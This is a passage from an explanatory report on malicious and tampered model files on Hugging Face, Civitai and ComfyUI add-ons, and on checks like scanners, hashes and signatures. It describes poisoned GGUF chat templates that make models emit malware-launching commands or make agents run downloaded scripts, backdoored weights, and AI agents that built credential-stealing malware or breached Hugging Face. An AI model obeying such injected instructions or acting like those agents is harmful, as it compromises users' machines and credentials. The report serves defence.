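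VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, began scanning files on Hugging Face in 2025. Visitors can see its findings before they download a file, and if it detects something unsafe, they can follow a link to the full report (Neowin, *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*). Cisco has also announced that it will scan every public file on the site with an updated ClamAV engine. These scanners are not fully independent. VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan, so a file that gets past those tools on Hugging Face may get past them at VirusTotal too.

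Hugging Face's documentation describes warnings but doesn't mention blocking downloads. Trail of Bits describes the warning as "a little tag" next to the file. Hugging Face does disable whole repositories (the collections of files that make up a model's page), but in the cases below it usually did so after outside researchers found the malware.

The scans may also leave out large files. Hugging Face says it runs every file through a malware scanner, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a 2 GB limit from the company's documentation. A typical Stable Diffusion checkpoint is about twice that size.

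The hub itself can also come under attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Pickle malware from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face as dangerous. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% of them used PyTorch and the rest TensorFlow Keras. About a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. Security researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests.

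In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Their creator had used an unusual compression format, and the pickles inside were broken partway through. Picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the malicious ones, which came before the break, would still run.

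ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed picklescan to handle broken files. The danger to ordinary users was probably small, because the unusual compression also stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening the models. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reported that Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

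*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a simpler attack that appeared in March 2026. A repository was presented as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The repository has since been taken down.

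People who loaded only safetensors files would have avoided these attacks. That is not true of most of the other cases from 2026.

### Code shipped beside the weights

Some models come with Python files because their architecture is too new or unusual for existing programs. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many programs use to load language models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that lets these files run. Once a user turns it on, the code can do anything a malicious pickle could, even if the weights are in safetensors. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of this practice on model hubs, including Hugging Face.

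In autumn 2026, attackers used 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories to target owners of servers with graphics cards and install hidden cryptocurrency miners or backdoors. The security company Pluto Security found the repositories under seven accounts, and most posed as small test versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026) puts total downloads at more than 32,000 in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. One repository, which contained no model, had 28,412 of those downloads.

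JFrog's and Protect AI's scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face had blocked the most popular one by the time Antipov wrote, but a copy under another account was still available. The number of infected servers is unknown. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, so at least some of the miners had worked.

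On 24 November JFrog found a smaller campaign that an AI agent had apparently built and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it. The agent tried the model on its own machine, and this sent the agent's keys to a public page on Hugging Face. Investigators could then identify the agent but not the person directing it.

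That model also contained malicious pickles. Five hours later the same account published another model that contained only code, with no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The number of downloads is unclear, but JFrog found no real victim.

An attacker can also ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a file from the repository. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

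The fake topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

Refusing to run a model's code removes most of this risk, but only if the loading program works properly. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even with `trust_remote_code` turned off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) notes that the flaw affected organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security advice. Users therefore need to update these programs as well as choose safe files.

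### Malspark's scan of 3.27 million repositories

GGUF is a file format for running language models on a home computer. It stores a model's weights and settings together with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The "victims" in the title are downloads, because Hugging Face does not count people.

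Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that software for loading GGUF files never reads. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. The account uploaded the files with harmless chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. Loading the model did nothing harmful by itself, because the user had to copy and run the command.

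The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a message contained a common phrase, the template secretly added an instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

*Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Hugging Face then disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the download count had reached 2,807 by 28 November. A copy of one timdedid model was still available the next day from Ollama, another source of models for home use.

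Safetensors would have blocked only half of the Mir2k attack. The safetensors loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, so an attacker couldn't hide a program there. But language models in safetensors format also use chat templates, usually stored in a separate file, and a poisoned template works the same way wherever it is stored.

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. All five were among the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal mentions, so the rate for those was about 22 per million.

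Both rates are lower bounds. Malspark looked for harmful chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so the scan would probably have missed a malicious Python script like those in the fake Qwen2 models. The scan also covered only what was online that day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog found. Any attack that used a trick unknown to Malspark would also be missing from the count.

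The rate per repository is also a poor guide to a user's chance of downloading malware, because some repositories get far more downloads than others. The most popular fake Qwen2 model had almost 12 times as many downloads as all five of Malspark's finds combined.

### Add-ons for ComfyUI

Most Civitai users make pictures, so they have little reason to load a Qwen2 model or a chat template. Their closest equivalent to code that accompanies model weights is an add-on for ComfyUI, a program many of them use to run image models. Users build a workflow by connecting blocks called nodes, each doing one job, such as loading a checkpoint or enlarging a picture. Anyone can write new nodes, which are ordinary Python code that runs with the user's permissions.

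People also share their workflows, often embedded in the images they made with them. A shared workflow may need several add-ons from developers the user has never heard of. Installing those add-ons means running their developers' code, even if every checkpoint in the workflow is a safetensors file.

In June 2024 a Reddit user warned that an add-on called ComfyUI_LLMVISION was stealing browser passwords, card details and browsing history, and sending them to a Discord server. The malicious code was in altered copies of two well-known libraries that the add-on installed, so a quick look at the add-on's own files might not have revealed it.

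An honest developer's add-on can also become dangerous if attackers compromise software it depends on. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into several versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library used by the popular ComfyUI add-on Impact Pack. People who installed or updated Impact Pack while those versions were available could receive the miner.

Civitai's scans of model files would not have caught either attack, since the code reached users through other websites.

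### Tampered weights and harmful purposes

A model can also give harmful output without running any malicious code. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered the language model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise answered normally. It then put the model on Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. The change was in the weights, so an antivirus or import scan would have found nothing, and saving the weights as safetensors would have preserved the change.

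In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) did something similar with Stable Diffusion by altering the part of the model that processes the prompt. A single unusual character, such as a letter from another alphabet, then made the model follow a hidden description they had chosen. The model still worked as usual with ordinary prompts, so a few test pictures would probably not reveal the change.

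For a hobbyist, the likely result is an unwanted picture, which is far less serious than a stolen password. Düzgün notes that weights can also hide a program. The 2021 study *EvilModel* stored malware in the least important digits of a model's numbers, but the malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

A safe weight format also does not stop people from uploading models made for abuse. A LoRA designed to make sexual images of a real person without their consent can be a valid safetensors file that passes every malware scan. Wagner and Cetinic found a significant rise on Civitai in models intended to imitate real people. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hubs need content rules and moderators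 to deal with such models, because the files work as their creators intended.

### Hashes, signatures and publishers

Hashes are good for recognising a file that someone has already examined. Cornelißen identified the copy on Ollama without downloading it, by comparing its hash with the one Malspark had published. A user can also record the hash of a version they trust and check that later downloads match it.

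This would have exposed Mir2k's template change, because a GGUF file contains its template. In a safetensors repository, however, an attacker could change a separate template or script without changing the hash of the weights. Recording the commit is safer because it identifies one exact version of all the files in the repository.

On Hugging Face, publishers can sign their changes with a private key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face says this guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. A signature is most useful if someone breaks into the hub. An intruder might replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it, but could not produce a valid signature without the publisher's private key. Users would need to get the public key from somewhere other than the hub, which few hobbyists are likely to do.

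Verified accounts are easier to use, because the hub checks the publisher's identity and shows the result on the page. The fake Privacy Filter's downloads and likes made it look popular, but a visitor who expected a verification mark on OpenAI's models would have had a reason to doubt it. A familiar name proves little without verification. Researchers at Checkmarx, a security company, found that the account name "checkpoints" was free on Hugging Face and registered it so that an attacker couldn't.

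Verification would help less on Civitai, where many creators are hobbyists who publish under a username and may not want to reveal who they are. Users can still check an account's age and what else it has published. Mir2k, for example, was a new account with 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon. An account's history is weaker evidence than a verified identity, and it offers no protection if an attacker takes over a trusted creator's account.
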